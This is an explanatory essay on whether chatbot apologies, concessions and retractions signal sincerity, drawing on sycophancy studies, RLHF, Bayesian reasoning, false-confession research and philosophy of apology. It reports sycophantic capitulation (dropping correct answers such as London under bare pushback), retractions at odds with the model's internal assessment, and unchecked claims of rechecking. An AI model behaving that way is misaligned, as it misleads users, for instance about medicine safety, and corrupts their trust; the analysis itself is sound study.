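# Apologies, concessions and self-correction as signs of an AI's sincerity

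## What can it mean when an AI says "You're right, I apologise"?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. When a user disputes an answer, the model often apologises, agrees that the user is right, or takes back what it said. Many readers see honesty or humility in such a reply. Whether they should depends partly on what apologies and retractions are, which philosophers have worked out. It also depends on how models behave when challenged, which computer scientists measure, and on how people's trust in a machine recovers after a mistake, which psychologists test.

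A user asks a chatbot for the capital of the United Kingdom, it answers London, and the user replies that this is completely false. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (Alnasser, Çetinkaya and colleagues, 2026) gives this exchange two possible endings. In one, the model says the user is absolutely right, apologises for the oversight and names Edinburgh. In the other, it apologises and repeats that the capital is London. The user gives no reason in either version, and the apology is much the same, but the model keeps its correct answer only in the second.

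### The acts inside the reply

*Pushback* is a user's objection to a model's answer, with or without a reason or evidence. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) used four kinds in their experiments for *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale*: plain doubt, the claim that an expert or source disagrees, an expression of distress or disappointment, and an appeal to what other people think. None of these contains an argument about the question itself, though an expert's contrary view would be some evidence if the user were reporting it truthfully.

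A reply to pushback can combine several acts. An *apology* is an expression of regret or fault, such as "I'm sorry, you're right", whether or not the answer changes. *AI Apology*, a research review by Harland, Dazeley and colleagues (2024), lists twelve components of a full apology, including a cue word such as "sorry", acceptance of responsibility, an explanation, a promise to reform and an offer of repair. Its example is a café server who spills coffee over a customer's book, admits to having looked at a phone, promises to put it away and offers a new book. A chatbot's "I apologise for the oversight" contains the cue word and a little acceptance of responsibility. When a chatbot has given a wrong answer, the natural repair is to give the right one. In the London exchange, the original answer was right, and the supposed repair made it wrong.

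A *concession* grants that the user is wholly or partly right. "You're absolutely right" is a full concession. A model can truthfully make a partial one, such as "you have a point about Edinburgh's status in Scotland", while keeping London as its answer.

In a *retraction*, the speaker says that their own earlier statement was false. Philosophers of language distinguish this from an apology, though the two are easily confused. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Speech Acts* notes that someone who throws a punch can only apologise and perhaps make amends, while someone who makes a claim can also withdraw it. According to Caponetto's *Actually, Scratch That!*, someone who asserts something is obliged to give reasons for it if a listener asks, and a retraction ends that obligation. An apology for an offensive remark does not, since the speaker may regret saying it but still believe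 it is true. Caponetto also describes amendment, in which a speaker adjusts a claim but still asserts something, like the trial witness who first testified that a woman "clung" to them and then that she "collapsed" on them.

Retraction in Caponetto's sense covers more than admissions of falsehood. For example, Al Gore took back his concession of the 2000 presidential election because the count in Florida had tightened. A narrower sense is more useful for chatbots. *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?* (Yang and Jia, 2025) defines retraction as a model acknowledging that its answer was incorrect, whether or not it then gives a correct one. Yang and Jia study models that do this unprompted, but "retraction" also fits an acknowledgement that follows pushback.

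The last element is the *replacement* of the old claim with a new one. Alnasser and colleagues sort what happens to a challenged claim into four outcomes: the model maintains it, modifies it (usually by softening it), abandons it with nothing in its place, or replaces it. They separately record the reply's tone and whether it contains an explicit apology. This separation is necessary because most of the explicit apologies in their data came with the original claim intact. Two people who independently labelled the same 100 replies agreed almost perfectly on whether an apology was present (a kappa of 0.91, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). Their kappa for what had happened to the claim was only 0.54, largely because it is hard to distinguish restating a claim from softening it. Readers can therefore identify an apology more confidently than they can tell what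 happened to the claim, and they can infer little about the claim from the apology.

### Four cases behind one apology

How well a model did in such an exchange depends on whether its first answer was right and whether it kept that answer or conceded, which gives four cases.

| | The model holds its answer | The model gives way |
|---|---|---|
| The first answer was right | Justified persistence (London, then London) | Capitulation (London, then Edinburgh) |
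| The first answer was wrong | Stubbornness (Edinburgh, then Edinburgh) | Self-correction (Edinburgh, then London) |

The same apology can open the reply in all four cases. A careful reader can usually tell which column applies by checking whether the second answer matches the first. Identifying the row is harder, because the reader has to know whether the first answer was right. Most readers know the capital of the United Kingdom, so the London case looks absurd, but a person who asks whether two medicines are safe together asks because they do not know. If the model first warns against the combination and then, after some pushback, apologises and calls it safe, its reply may be word for word the same whether it is correcting an error or capitulating. Aamir and Bin Adil observe that the user who doubts a correct answer is the one least equipped to notice that the retraction is wrong.

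Both rows of the table need counting. Some studies counted only how often models abandoned right answers, but a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly on that measure and could never correct a mistake. *Room to Reconsider* (Lee, 2026) therefore reports both how often a model goes from right to wrong after an uninformative "Are you sure?" and how often it goes from wrong to right. Lee uses the label "verbal-only" agreement for replies that open with a concession but keep a correct answer. These belong with justified persistence, although a hurried reader could easily mistake them for giving way.

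Some cases do not fit the table neatly. A model may drop its answer without committing to another, which Aamir and Bin Adil count separately as abandonment. It may also replace one wrong answer with another, such as Manchester with Edinburgh. The retraction is then correct, but the change is not *self-correction*, which means replacing one's own wrong statement with a right one, unprompted or after a challenge.

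A deeper difficulty is that *capitulation* depends on why the model changed its answer. The word means giving up an answer because the user objected, without new evidence or a new reason. If a user pastes in a convincing forgery and the model drops a right answer because of it, the model has made a mistake but has not capitulated. A model may also abandon a wrong answer merely because the user sounded displeased, and land on the right one. This counts as self-correction by outcome, even though the process may be the same one that leads a model to change a correct "London" to "Edinburgh". The table sorts by outcome, so it works best for bare objections, where the user has supplied nothing that could justify a change.

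### Training on approval, and sycophancy

How a chat model responds when challenged depends a good deal on how its developers train it. The model first learns to predict text, and then the developers adjust it so that its replies suit its users. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this adjustment. The company first tunes the model on examples of good replies. The model then writes replies to many prompts, the training system scores them, and each update makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The scores reflect, among other things, whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

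Some of this scoring comes from human choices. A person picks the better of two replies to the same prompt, and from many such choices a separate model learns to predict which replies people will prefer. This is usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback. But Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) explain in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that if raters favour replies that agree with what they already think, the scoring model can learn to reward agreement for its own sake.

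*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to say what pleases the user rather than what is accurate. In ordinary speech, calling someone a sycophant implies a motive. Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, trace the word to ancient Greece and describe its historical sense as calculated insincerity for personal gain, which presupposes a person with something to gain. AI researchers mostly drop the motive and use the word for a pattern in the output. Batzner and colleagues also criticise this research for not examining how people perceive the behaviour.

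Agreement alone is not sycophancy, since users are often right. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only when it meets three conditions: (1) the user gives a cue, such as a stated belief or an objection, (2) the model shifts towards it, and (3) the shift damages the reply's grounding in fact, its expression of uncertainty, its readiness to correct the user or some similar quality. Changing the answer from London to Edinburgh meets all three. If the model had started with Edinburgh and changed to London after the user linked to a government page, the reply would meet only the first two, and Li and colleagues would call the change appropriate updating.

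An apology is harder to classify when the model keeps its answer that the capital is London. Li and colleagues' test does not count this as sycophancy, because politeness alone is not a shift. Alnasser and colleagues consider it a subtler form of sycophancy, because a user may read the apology as a correction and accept an answer the model never reconsidered. Li and colleagues seem right when the model merely says sorry and clearly restates the correct answer, since the answer is still accurate. But a model that says "You're absolutely right, the capital is London" endorses the user's false claim and contradicts it in the same sentence.

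### Two senses of sincerity

On the standard account in *Speech Acts*, an utterance is sincere only if the speaker is in the state of mind it expresses. An assertion expresses belief and an apology expresses regret. "You're right, I apologise, it is Edinburgh" is both, so it can be sincere about the belief, the regret, both or neither. People arguing about whether the model "really meant it" can't make progress until they specify whether they are asking about belief or regret.

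To apologise with *moral sincerity* is to mean it as a person does, feeling regret and accepting responsibility. In *Chatbot apologies*, Magnus, Buccella and D'Cruz (2025) contrast this with rote apologies, such as a bank's recorded message apologising for the delay to a customer on hold. In one of their examples, a user told Microsoft's Copilot that a wrong answer had cost them $130, and Copilot replied that it was really sorry and understood how frustrating this could be. A friend who said this would normally feel some sympathy, but Magnus and colleagues argue that a chatbot feels none.

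*Informational sincerity*, a much weaker requirement, is the match between what a model says about its answer and its internal assessment of that answer. If the model's internal states still mark London as correct while it writes that London was a mistake, the retraction is insincere in this sense, whether or not machines have feelings. Researchers can look for such an assessment by training a simple classifier, called a probe, to read from the model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true. Yang and Jia call what their probe detects the model's belief, and distinguish it from both the truth and what the model can show it knows when asked differently. For example, a model asked for a politician born in New York City may offer Hillary Clinton, yet correctly name another city when asked separately where she was born. The model's belief in this sense can therefore vary with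 the moment and the question, which complicates measuring informational sincerity but doesn't prevent it.

It also cuts across the four cases. A capitulation would be sincere if the pushback had actually shifted the model's internal assessment towards Edinburgh, and a self-correction would be insincere if the model gave the right answer while its internal assessment still favoured the wrong one. Most of the available evidence concerns informational sincerity, because experiments can test it. Research on how people react to apologies doesn't need to settle the moral question. *Who's Sorry Now* (Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues, 2025) compared users' preferences among chatbot apologies, which required only that the words would count as an apology if a person said them sincerely.

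### Trust, and what giving way is evidence of

Apologies matter to designers of machines because they may restore trust. Harland and colleagues use a definition from organisational research, in which trust is the willingness to be vulnerable to someone because one expects them to behave well and have good intentions. It depends on the other party's ability, integrity and benevolence. *Trust repair* covers anything said or done to win trust back after a failure, including apologies, denials, explanations and promises. Researchers divide these failures into *competence violations*, which involve inability or error, and *integrity violations*, which involve dishonesty or bad intent.

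Capitulation fits this scheme awkwardly. A model that names Edinburgh out of ignorance has shown a lack of competence. One that names Edinburgh to please the user, while its internal states still favour London, has done something closer to a breach of integrity, though the user sees the same sentence in both cases. An apology also ordinarily follows a failure, but here the model apologises for a right answer and fails by abandoning it in the same reply. If the apology then raises the user's trust, it does harm. Harland and colleagues count too much trust as a problem, as well as too little, because it leads people to rely on a system when they should not.

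Finding out whether people treat an AI's concessions as evidence of honesty takes experiments on people. Whether they are right to do so depends on the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable a signal is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. A signal with a ratio of 1 is not evidence either way. In an invented example, users challenge 1,000 of a model's answers, of which 900 were right. The model apologises after 60% of the challenges to wrong answers and 20% of the challenges to right ones. The ratio is 3, so an apology is some evidence of error. But the model apologises for 60 wrong answers and 180 right ones, so a reader who took each apology as proof of a mistake would be wrong three times out of four.

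The same arithmetic applies to honesty. An honest model backs down when it has found an error or been given a good reason. A placating model backs down in those cases and in many others. Backing down could therefore be less likely from an honest model than from a placating one (a likelihood ratio below 1), in which case it would be evidence against the model's honesty.

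## Why does admitting an error make a speaker seem honest?

It is usually reasonable to think better of a person who admits a mistake. The speaker tends to lose something by admitting it, such as money, reputation or the argument itself, and people seldom accept such losses for no reason. But this reasoning relies on assumptions about the speaker that may not hold for a chatbot trained to please its users.

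### Speaking against one's own interest

A politician who praises environmental protection to environmentalists may believe what he says or may just want their votes. If he tells them that a regulation is too strict, he can hardly be after their votes. Petty, Fleming and colleagues (2002) explain that listeners then assume he is telling the truth, reasoning that the merits of the case must have outweighed his self-interest. Rozenberg Quarterly's *Being Human Chapter 8 Persuasion* describes a 1966 experiment by Walster, Aronson and colleagues in which a criminal was very persuasive when he argued for stronger law enforcement.

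Wood (1978), in *Generality of the causal inference mediation of opinion change*, describes an experiment she ran with Eagly and Chaiken. Participants read about a town whose main company had to change how it disposed of its waste. A quick change would put the company's finances at risk, and a gradual one would put the river at risk. A lawyer running for mayor gave a speech favoring the environmental side. When participants knew that his audience already agreed with him, they judged him insincere and found him unpersuasive. Other participants learned about his background instead, and if he had worked with environmental interests, they thought he was sincere but had a slanted view of the facts. So people can distinguish a speaker who may not believe what he says from one who believes it for poor reasons.

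Wood relates these results to the psychologist Harold Kelley's principle that people give less weight to one possible cause of a statement when they can see another. If the lawyer had a motive for saying that the river was in danger, his statement is weaker evidence that it was.

A chatbot's "You're absolutely right" admits an error, which looks like a statement against interest. But it also agrees with the only person in the audience, and agreeing with the audience is what made the lawyer seem insincere. A user who notices only the admission will credit the chatbot with a sincerity that the lawyer's listeners doubted. Wood expected that people might resist even an apparently unbiased speaker whose position was very far from their own. That resistance wouldn't protect users from a chatbot that capitulates, because a full concession states the user's own opinion.

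### Revealing a fault before others do

Trial lawyers sometimes reveal damaging facts about their own client before the other side can. Psychologists call this "stealing thunder". Williams, Bourgeois and Croyle (1993), in *The Effects of Stealing Thunder in Criminal and Civil Trials*, gave 257 college students one of three versions of an assault trial. Either nobody mentioned damaging evidence about the defendant, or the prosecutor raised it, or the defence lawyer raised it and the prosecutor then repeated it. In a second study, 148 students heard a negligence case in which a witness either revealed damaging information about himself or left the opposing lawyer to reveal it. In both studies, revealing the information first significantly reduced the harm it did, apparently by making the person who revealed it seem more credible.

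Vaughan-Johnston, Guyer and colleagues (2024), in *Disclosure and identification information increase the benefits of stealing thunder*, asked what a confession should contain. They told 201 Canadian students about a politician called Brian, who campaigned against corruption but whose team had accepted money from a prohibited donor. In every version he gave the money back. On a scale from 1 to 9, students rated his trustworthiness at 3.76 when an oversight committee revealed the donation and 4.75 when he revealed it himself. The rating was higher still when he also explained why he had come forward (5.63) or how his team had found the problem (5.73). The same pattern held when the researchers pooled six experiments with 1,573 participants, although the effects were modest and the explanations did not make him seem more expert.

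A chatbot is in roughly Brian's position when it spontaneously says its last answer was wrong, but not when it apologises after pushback, because by then the user has found the error or thinks they have. Vaughan-Johnston and colleagues cite research showing that people gain more credibility from confessing when nobody else was likely to find out.

The extra trust that Brian earned by explaining himself is more worrying, because students could not check whether his team had carried out an extensive investigation. A language model can write "On checking my reasoning again, I see where I went wrong" about as easily as any other sentence, whether or not it checked anything.

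### Paying for an apology

Ohtsubo and Watanabe (2009), in *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?*, start from the idea in biology that a signal is reliable if only those who have the quality it advertises are willing or able to make the sacrifice it requires. They imagine two kinds of offender: one who did harm by accident and values the relationship with the victim, and one who is exploitative and doesn't value it. Both can say "I'm sorry" without sacrificing anything, so the victim can't tell from the words alone which kind of person is speaking.

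Suppose the offender gained *e* from the offence and would gain *c* from each future round of cooperation, and the relationship continues from one round to the next with probability *w*. The expected number of future rounds is *w* + *w*² + *w*³ + …, which equals *w*/(1 − *w*). An apology that costs *a* separates the two kinds of offender when

*e* < *a* < *c* × *w*/(1 − *w*).

For example, suppose an offence gains the offender 10, each round of cooperation is worth 5, and the chance of continuing after each round is 0.9. The relationship can then be expected to last nine more rounds, worth 45 in total. Someone who wants to keep it will give up 20 to apologise, but an exploiter won't, because we assume that exploiters never give up more than the 10 they gained from the offence.

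Ohtsubo and Watanabe tested whether people judge an apology's sincerity by its cost. In one experiment, 42 Japanese students were led to believe that a partner had divided 1,000 yen between them and kept 800. Every student received the same handwritten message: "I am sorry but I had no choice." Half thought the partner had paid 500 yen to send it, and half thought sending it was free. Students rated the paid apology as much more sincere, by 1.11 standard deviations. Only 1 of the 21 who received it sent a complaint, compared with 7 of the 21 who received the free one. The fee supposedly went to the experimenter, so the students weren't simply responding to compensation.

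The effort or inconvenience also has to be part of the apology. In a follow-up, participants read about someone who had waited an hour outside their workplace to apologise, and rated this person's sincerity at 4.67 on average. When the apologiser had been stuck at a station for an hour because of a train accident, the average was 3.41. For the same reason, the computing power a chatbot uses to write an apology is not a sign of sincerity, because it would have used about as much to write anything else.

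In *Apology Cost Is More Strongly Associated With Perceived Sincerity Than Forgiveness*, Ohtsubo and Higuchi found that an apology's cost was more closely tied to how sincere it seemed than to whether the offender was forgiven, though they failed to reproduce an earlier pattern in how cost and intention affect perceived sincerity and forgiveness. None of these experiments could show whether participants judged sincerity correctly, because the researchers had invented the offenders.

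### How much an admission is worth as evidence

Bayes' theorem shows how far an admission should change a listener's mind. The probability that a speaker was wrong, given an admission, is P(admission | wrong) × P(wrong) / P(admission). The probability that the speaker was right has the same form, with "right" in place of "wrong". Dividing one by the other removes P(admission) and leaves

**posterior odds that the speaker was wrong = prior odds × P(admission | wrong) / P(admission | right).**

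The fraction at the end is the likelihood ratio. Arguments that an admission is credible because it is damaging or against the speaker's interest concern the denominator, P(admission | right). This should be small because people who were right have good reason not to say they were wrong.

In an invented example, a proud expert is wrong one time in ten, admits only 20% of his errors, and disowns 1% of his correct answers. He is 20 times as likely to admit an error when he is wrong as when he is right, a likelihood ratio of 20. An admission therefore changes the odds that he was wrong from 1:9 to 20:9, which raises the probability from 10% to about 69%. A chatbot that is also wrong one time in ten apologises for 95% of its wrong answers and 80% of its right ones. Its likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so an apology raises the probability of error only from 10% to about 12%. The chatbot admits far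 more of its mistakes than the expert does, but each admission is much weaker evidence that it was wrong.

If a chatbot apologizes equally often whether it was right or wrong, neither an apology nor a refusal to back down gives the user any evidence about whether its answer was correct. Researchers can measure how often it apologizes in each case by challenging answers they know to be right or wrong.

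The user's objection should be counted as evidence separately from the chatbot's admission of error. If a cardiologist disputes a chatbot's answer about a heart drug, the answer may well be wrong, and the estimated odds of an error should reflect that before the chatbot replies. If the chatbot agrees with every objection, its agreement adds no evidence, even though two parties seem to have reached the same view independently.

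### A speaker trained for approval

A person who says "I was wrong" may lose face or the argument, but a chatbot loses nothing comparable by writing the same words. In Ohtsubo and Watanabe's inequality, this loss, *a*, is then zero, so a careful speaker and a placating one would both apologise.

For some chatbots, the against-interest argument may work in reverse. Shapira and colleagues explained that human raters who favour agreement can teach the scoring model to reward it. Training then encourages the chatbot to concede, so standing firm goes against the incentive. This can happen whenever training makes agreement more likely regardless of whether the user is right, even if the chatbot doesn't want approval.

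But a signal can be informative even when the sender gives up nothing to send it. People rightly leave a building when a smoke alarm sounds because the alarm's makers designed it to respond to smoke. Ohtsubo and Watanabe accept that such signals can be honest when the sender and receiver share enough interests. They discuss Silk, Kaldor and Boyd's theory that female monkeys' grunts can reliably show peaceful intentions without any sacrifice by the caller. If other monkeys stop trusting a monkey's grunts after one deception, it stands to lose more in future encounters than it can gain by deceiving them once.

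Training could tie a chatbot's apologies to accuracy in a similar way. Suppose that either the chatbot's first answer or the user's alternative is correct, and that training gives 1 point for ending on the correct one. If the first answer has probability *p* of being right, keeping it scores *p* points on average and conceding scores 1 − *p*. The best policy is to concede only when *p* is below one half, so a concession is evidence of error. If training also gives a bonus of *b* points for agreeing with the user, conceding scores higher on average whenever *p* is below (1 + *b*)/2. With a bonus of 0.6, the best policy is to abandon any answer that is less than 80% likely to be right. With a bonus of 1 or more, the chatbot never scores higher on average by keeping its answer, and if it always concedes, a concession is equally likely whether the answer was right or wrong, which is a likelihood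 ratio of 1.

An AI's apologies aren't worthless as evidence of sincerity just because they are easy to make. How much they show depends on how strongly training rewarded accuracy compared with agreement, which a user can't tell from the wording, and on whether the graders knew the right answer. A user who accepts a false retraction about a medicine may never discover the error, whereas a monkey that trusts a false signal soon does.

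### Confessions to things that never happened

Criminal confessions show how badly people can misjudge an admission made under pressure. *Police-Induced Confessions, 2.0* (Kassin, Cleary and colleagues, 2025) reviews decades of research on innocent people who confessed. The US National Registry of Exonerations has recorded more than 3,600 wrongful convictions since 1989, and the convicted person had confessed in 13% of them. We can't calculate a likelihood ratio from these figures because nobody knows how many confessions are false overall, but they do show that P(admission | right), here the probability that an innocent person confesses, is well above zero even for a charge as serious as murder.

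Some of these people gave *compliant* false confessions, meaning they knew they were innocent but confessed to end the interrogation or in hope of going home. Five teenagers confessed after the 1989 attack on a jogger in New York's Central Park. They immediately took their confessions back, but juries convicted them, and it took 13 years to clear their names.

In an *internalised* false confession, suspects come to believe that they may be guilty. In 1973, 18-year-old Peter Reilly found his mother dying. He had not killed her, but the police questioned him for hours and told him that he had failed an infallible lie-detector test. He began to doubt himself, then said, "Well, it really looks like I did it", and eventually described a vivid memory of killing her.

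Kassin and Kiechel (1996), in *The Social Psychology of False Confessions*, accused people doing a reaction-time task of damaging a computer by pressing the wrong key. All were innocent and at first denied it. A witness working with the researchers then said either that she had seen the participant press the key or that she had not. Participants who had worked fast and faced the false testimony were more likely to sign a confession than those who had worked slowly and faced no such testimony. They were also more likely to believe they had pressed the key and to invent details of how it happened.

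A chatbot that withdraws the answer "London" could be in either position, depending on whether the pushback changed only its reply or also its internal assessment.

People who hear a confession make too little allowance for the pressure behind it. Kassin and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants had been in the same room as a woman when someone stole money from an adjacent office. When told that she had denied the theft, 95% continued to vouch for her, but only 45% did when told that she had admitted it. Their review also covers a study of 132 experienced judges. Most recognised that a high-pressure confession was coerced and inadmissible, but it still substantially increased the number of guilty verdicts they gave. Mock jurors in another study said that such a confession had not influenced them, but it raised their conviction rate too.

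An analysis of 83 samples found that coerced confessions influenced jurors less than voluntary ones, but more than no confession at all. If users treat a chatbot's concessions the same way, warning them about sycophancy may help a little, but it probably won't stop them from giving those concessions too much weight.

False confessions can also be convincing. Researchers closely examined 20 of them and found sorrow, remorse or apologies in 40%. One innocent 16-year-old said this had been his first rape and would be his last. In a separate set of 66 false confessions, 62 contained accurate details that the public did not know. Some innocent suspects had picked these up from witnesses or rumours, and others had heard them from the detectives questioning them. Something similar can happen when a user suggests Edinburgh as an answer and the chatbot explains why Edinburgh is correct. The explanation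 may sound like independent confirmation even though the user supplied the answer.

Pressure can lead both suspects and chatbots to make admissions, whether or not they are true, but for different reasons. Suspects confess because they are frightened, exhausted or looking for a way out, while a chatbot concedes because of how it was trained and what the user has written.

### Do people apply these rules to machines?

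Nearly all of this evidence is about how people judge other people. The usual reason for extending it to chatbots is the "computers are social actors" (CASA) thesis that people treat computers with social features as if they were human. The thesis concerns behaviour, so it can apply to someone who thanks a voice assistant while knowing that it is a program. If it is right, a user may believe a chatbot's apology much as they would a colleague's, without deciding that the chatbot has a reputation to lose.

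The tendency to apply social rules to computers may not be universal. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show it, while older adults still do, particularly those aged 43 to 51. Some users may therefore not treat a chatbot's apology like a person's. But even those users might take an apology as a sign that the chatbot had checked its answer.

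CASA also leaves open which social rule people will apply to a chatbot. People reward speakers who admit mistakes, but they distrust speakers who tell an audience what it wants to hear. Participants in the mayoral experiment could apply the second rule because the researchers had told them what the audience thought. Chatbot users are themselves the audience, and they already think they are right, so they can easily explain the chatbot's agreement without assuming flattery. Some participants in chatbot experiments have indeed called a chatbot honest when it corrected itself.

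## Can a language model mean an apology?

A user asked Google's Gemini for a story about a surgeon, and it described a tall, lean man. When the user asked why it had assumed the surgeon was a man, Gemini replied that the user was absolutely right, attributed the assumption to its own subconscious bias and apologised for perpetuating a stereotype. Magnus and colleagues discuss this exchange in *Chatbot apologies*. They bluntly call chatbot apologies bullshit and argue that current chatbots cannot really apologise, even when their words suit the occasion.

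Philosophers use "bullshit" in Harry Frankfurt's sense, for statements that a speaker makes without caring whether they are true, whereas a liar deliberately says something false. Many writers have since applied the term to chatbots' factual claims. Magnus and colleagues concede that it doesn't quite fit apologies, which are sincere or insincere rather than true or false. They consider two ways to extend it. A speaker could be indifferent to whether the record of who did what wrong, which an apology relies on, is accurate, or to whether the apology succeeds as an apology. Magnus and colleagues don't much mind which version is adopted, because their main claim is that a chatbot isn't the kind of speaker, or the kind of moral agent, that can apologise.

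### What a serious apology requires

The philosopher Nick Smith calls the weightiest kind of apology a *categorical apology*. It has twelve typical features. The offender acknowledges what happened, accepts responsibility for it, and is in fact to blame. They admit the main harm rather than a lesser one, name the principle they broke, share that principle with the victim, and recognise the victim as a moral agent. They express unconditional regret to the victim and commit themselves to reform and redress. They also mean what they say, and feel an appropriate emotion such as guilt or sorrow.

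Copilot's reply to the user who had lost $130 does badly by this standard. Copilot lacked the sympathy it expressed, and it couldn't acknowledge the facts because the conversation had just begun and it had to ask what the wrong answer had been about.

But many human apologies also fall short of Smith's list. He offers it as a benchmark, not a definition, so falling short shows only that chatbots don't make the weightiest apologies. Magnus and colleagues accept this, and need further arguments to show that chatbots don't apologize at all.

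### Beliefs and the word "I"

On a common view, sincere assertion requires both belief and an intention to communicate. Emily Bender and colleagues deny that language models have any communicative intent when they produce text. If they are right, chatbots can't assert anything, and presumably can't apologise. Iwan Williams and Tim Bayne think the models behind advanced chatbots probably have representations at least somewhat like beliefs. Yang and Jia's probes give this view some support.

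Magnus and colleagues doubt that language models have beliefs, but argue that beliefs wouldn't be enough for an apology anyway. Apologising is *performative*, meaning the words do something instead of just describing something. A spectator at a cricket match may be right that the batter is out, but only the umpire can give the batter out. An apology likewise needs a speaker with the standing to make it.

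They also argue that an apology needs beliefs about oneself. A chatbot writes "I" because its training text is full of people writing "I", and repeating their first-person language doesn't produce first-person beliefs. Someone who hears a friend say "I am angry" concludes that the friend is angry, not that they themselves are.

This second argument is less convincing. Children also learn the word "I" from other people, and what matters is whether they then apply it correctly to themselves. A model that writes "I said Edinburgh earlier" has used the word correctly if Edinburgh appears in its own earlier reply.

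A model can apologize for something it never did. In an exchange on the blog AI Weirdness, a user told ChatGPT that it had advised a startup to hire a giraffe as chief executive and that the board wanted a formal apology. ChatGPT had never given this advice, but it said it was genuinely sorry and began to explain its recommendation. It may have been playing along with an obvious joke. If the false complaint were more plausible, a user would have trouble telling whether the model was playing along or had accepted the complaint as true.

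However strong these arguments are against apologies, they are weaker against retractions. "The answer above is false" expresses no regret and doesn't contain the word "I". If a model can represent an answer as false, it may be able to retract it without the self-awareness that Magnus and colleagues require for an apology.

### Answering for it afterwards

People who accept an apology assume that the offender can answer for what they did and credibly promise to behave better. Magnus and colleagues argue that chatbots can do neither, because they can't make plans or build long-term relationships. Many can't draw on a conversation once the user closes the window. Magnus and colleagues add that even if a chatbot does better after apologising, the improvement doesn't show that the apology expressed a decision to change.

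The point about memory depends on the product, because some chatbots already carry information from one conversation to the next, as Magnus and colleagues acknowledge. Researchers can test whether an apology predicts better behaviour. *From Apology to Action* (2026) examined agents built on language models that could apologise to each other, offer compensation, and then cooperate or defect. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini, compensation often accompanied mutual cooperation in some situations. Across all the models, though, neither compensation nor cooperative language reliably indicated better conduct, and some pairs of agents kept defecting after a friendly message and a payment.

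An agent that reliably kept its promises still wouldn't satisfy Magnus and colleagues, because they also require a change of heart. But a user who mainly wants to know whether the agent will repeat the mistake could reasonably settle for reliability.

Critics also complain that chatbots apologise whenever a user sounds aggrieved, whether or not the user has grounds. A person who did this to smooth things over might be deferential, but wouldn't be apologising sincerely. The available measurements fit this description. Alnasser and colleagues found explicit apologies in 22.5% of replies to mild challenges and 42.4% of replies to strong ones, without a matching rise in revised claims.

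### Apology as a useful pretence

Perhaps users can treat a chatbot's words as an apology without believing that they are one. Some philosophers take this approach to chatbots' assertions. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller call a machine's factual output "quasi-testimony" if it feels like testimony to the user and people expect it to be true. Fintan Mallory compares talking to a chatbot with playing make-believe.

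Mallory's idea relies on a distinction between two kinds of pretence. A child who climbs on the sofa and calls it a fire engine is interested in the imaginary fire engine, and a bathtub would do just as well. Someone who tells a friend to find Orion's belt and look up from there is interested in the actual stars. The pretence helps them find a real place in the sky even if neither of them believes there is a hunter there. Treating a chatbot's "London is the capital" as an assertion is like using Orion, because it directs the user to a claim about the world that may be true.

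Magnus and colleagues accept this for assertions but not for apologies. They argue that pretending a chatbot is sorry only adds to the story about the chatbot, and that users learn nothing from it about anything else. They make an exception for a chatbot that apologised more profusely for graver mistakes and refused to apologise when it had made none, because users could learn something from its apologies about what had gone wrong. Whether the pretence is useful therefore depends on how much more likely a particular model is to apologise when it has made a mistake than when it hasn't, which is an empirical question.

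Another reply is that feelings matter less to apologies than Magnus and colleagues suppose. Kureha (2023), in *On the moral permissibility of robot apologies*, follows a tradition that treats an apology as one of four ways to account for bad behaviour. Someone who apologises admits that they did the act, that it was wrong and that they are responsible. Someone who makes an excuse denies responsibility, someone who offers a justification denies that the act was wrong, and someone who issues a denial says they didn't do it. Apologies often express regret, but Kureha doesn't consider this essential.

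The first two admissions can be accurate in a chatbot's text even if there is no feeling behind them. Harland and colleagues also describe apology in practical terms, as a way for an AI system to recover after acting against people's wishes.

Responsibility is harder for a chatbot to supply. Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, argues that getting ChatGPT's help with an apology to a partner may improve the relationship even though the apology isn't fully authentic. A person still sends that apology and has to live up to it. But when a chatbot apologises for its own answer, it is unclear who, if anyone, has taken responsibility. *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* describes this as a general problem with machines that produce statements, promises and orders, since these normally commit the speaker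 to something that other people can demand. The paper argues that treating the chatbot as somebody's proxy doesn't solve the problem.

### Should anyone make a robot apologise?

Hiroshi Ishiguro and his colleagues programmed an android called Erica to say "I'm sorry" when its speech recognition failed, and to ask the person to repeat themselves. If that didn't work, Erica could tell the person to speak louder and more plainly. The researchers wanted the android and the user to share the blame so that the user would keep trying.

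Kureha asks whether it is acceptable to build such a machine. The case against it is that people tend to hold today's robots partly responsible, though robots can't bear responsibility, and an apology probably encourages this. The developers or operators then seem less responsible than they are and may feel less pressure to fix the fault. In an example Kureha takes from other researchers, a robot accidentally injures a child, apologises and promises to improve. The child may then trust it even if nobody has changed anything. When Microsoft's chatbot Tay spread hate speech in 2016, the company itself apologised and admitted that it hadn't tested the system well enough, and Kureha thinks this was appropriate.

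A defender of robot apologies could answer that users know the whole performance is fiction, as cinema audiences do. Kureha doubts this because of psychological research on how people perceive minds. People resist the idea that robots have feelings, but are more willing to credit them with self-control and moral judgement, the abilities that responsibility depends on. A user might therefore regard a robot's sorrow as pretence and still blame the robot.

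Even so, Kureha rejects a general ban. Erica's failure was trivial, and its developers had done nothing seriously wrong. People also apologise for things that aren't their fault, and some businesses supply staff to apologise on a client's behalf. He would decide case by case, mainly by how serious the wrongdoing was and how much people would blame the robot. By that test, the "sorry" in a chatbot's "sorry, you're right" may seem as harmless as Erica's apology for mishearing, but the "you're right" is harmful if it confirms a user's mistake about whether two medicines are safe together.

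Kureha also retells a Japanese comic in which a man's reception robots malfunction and start laughing at people. He sends a "Sorry Robot" to apologise for him at a press conference, and the public is furious. A similar substitution took place at the start of 2026, but much of the press treated the machine's apology as genuine.

### Grok's apology and non-apology

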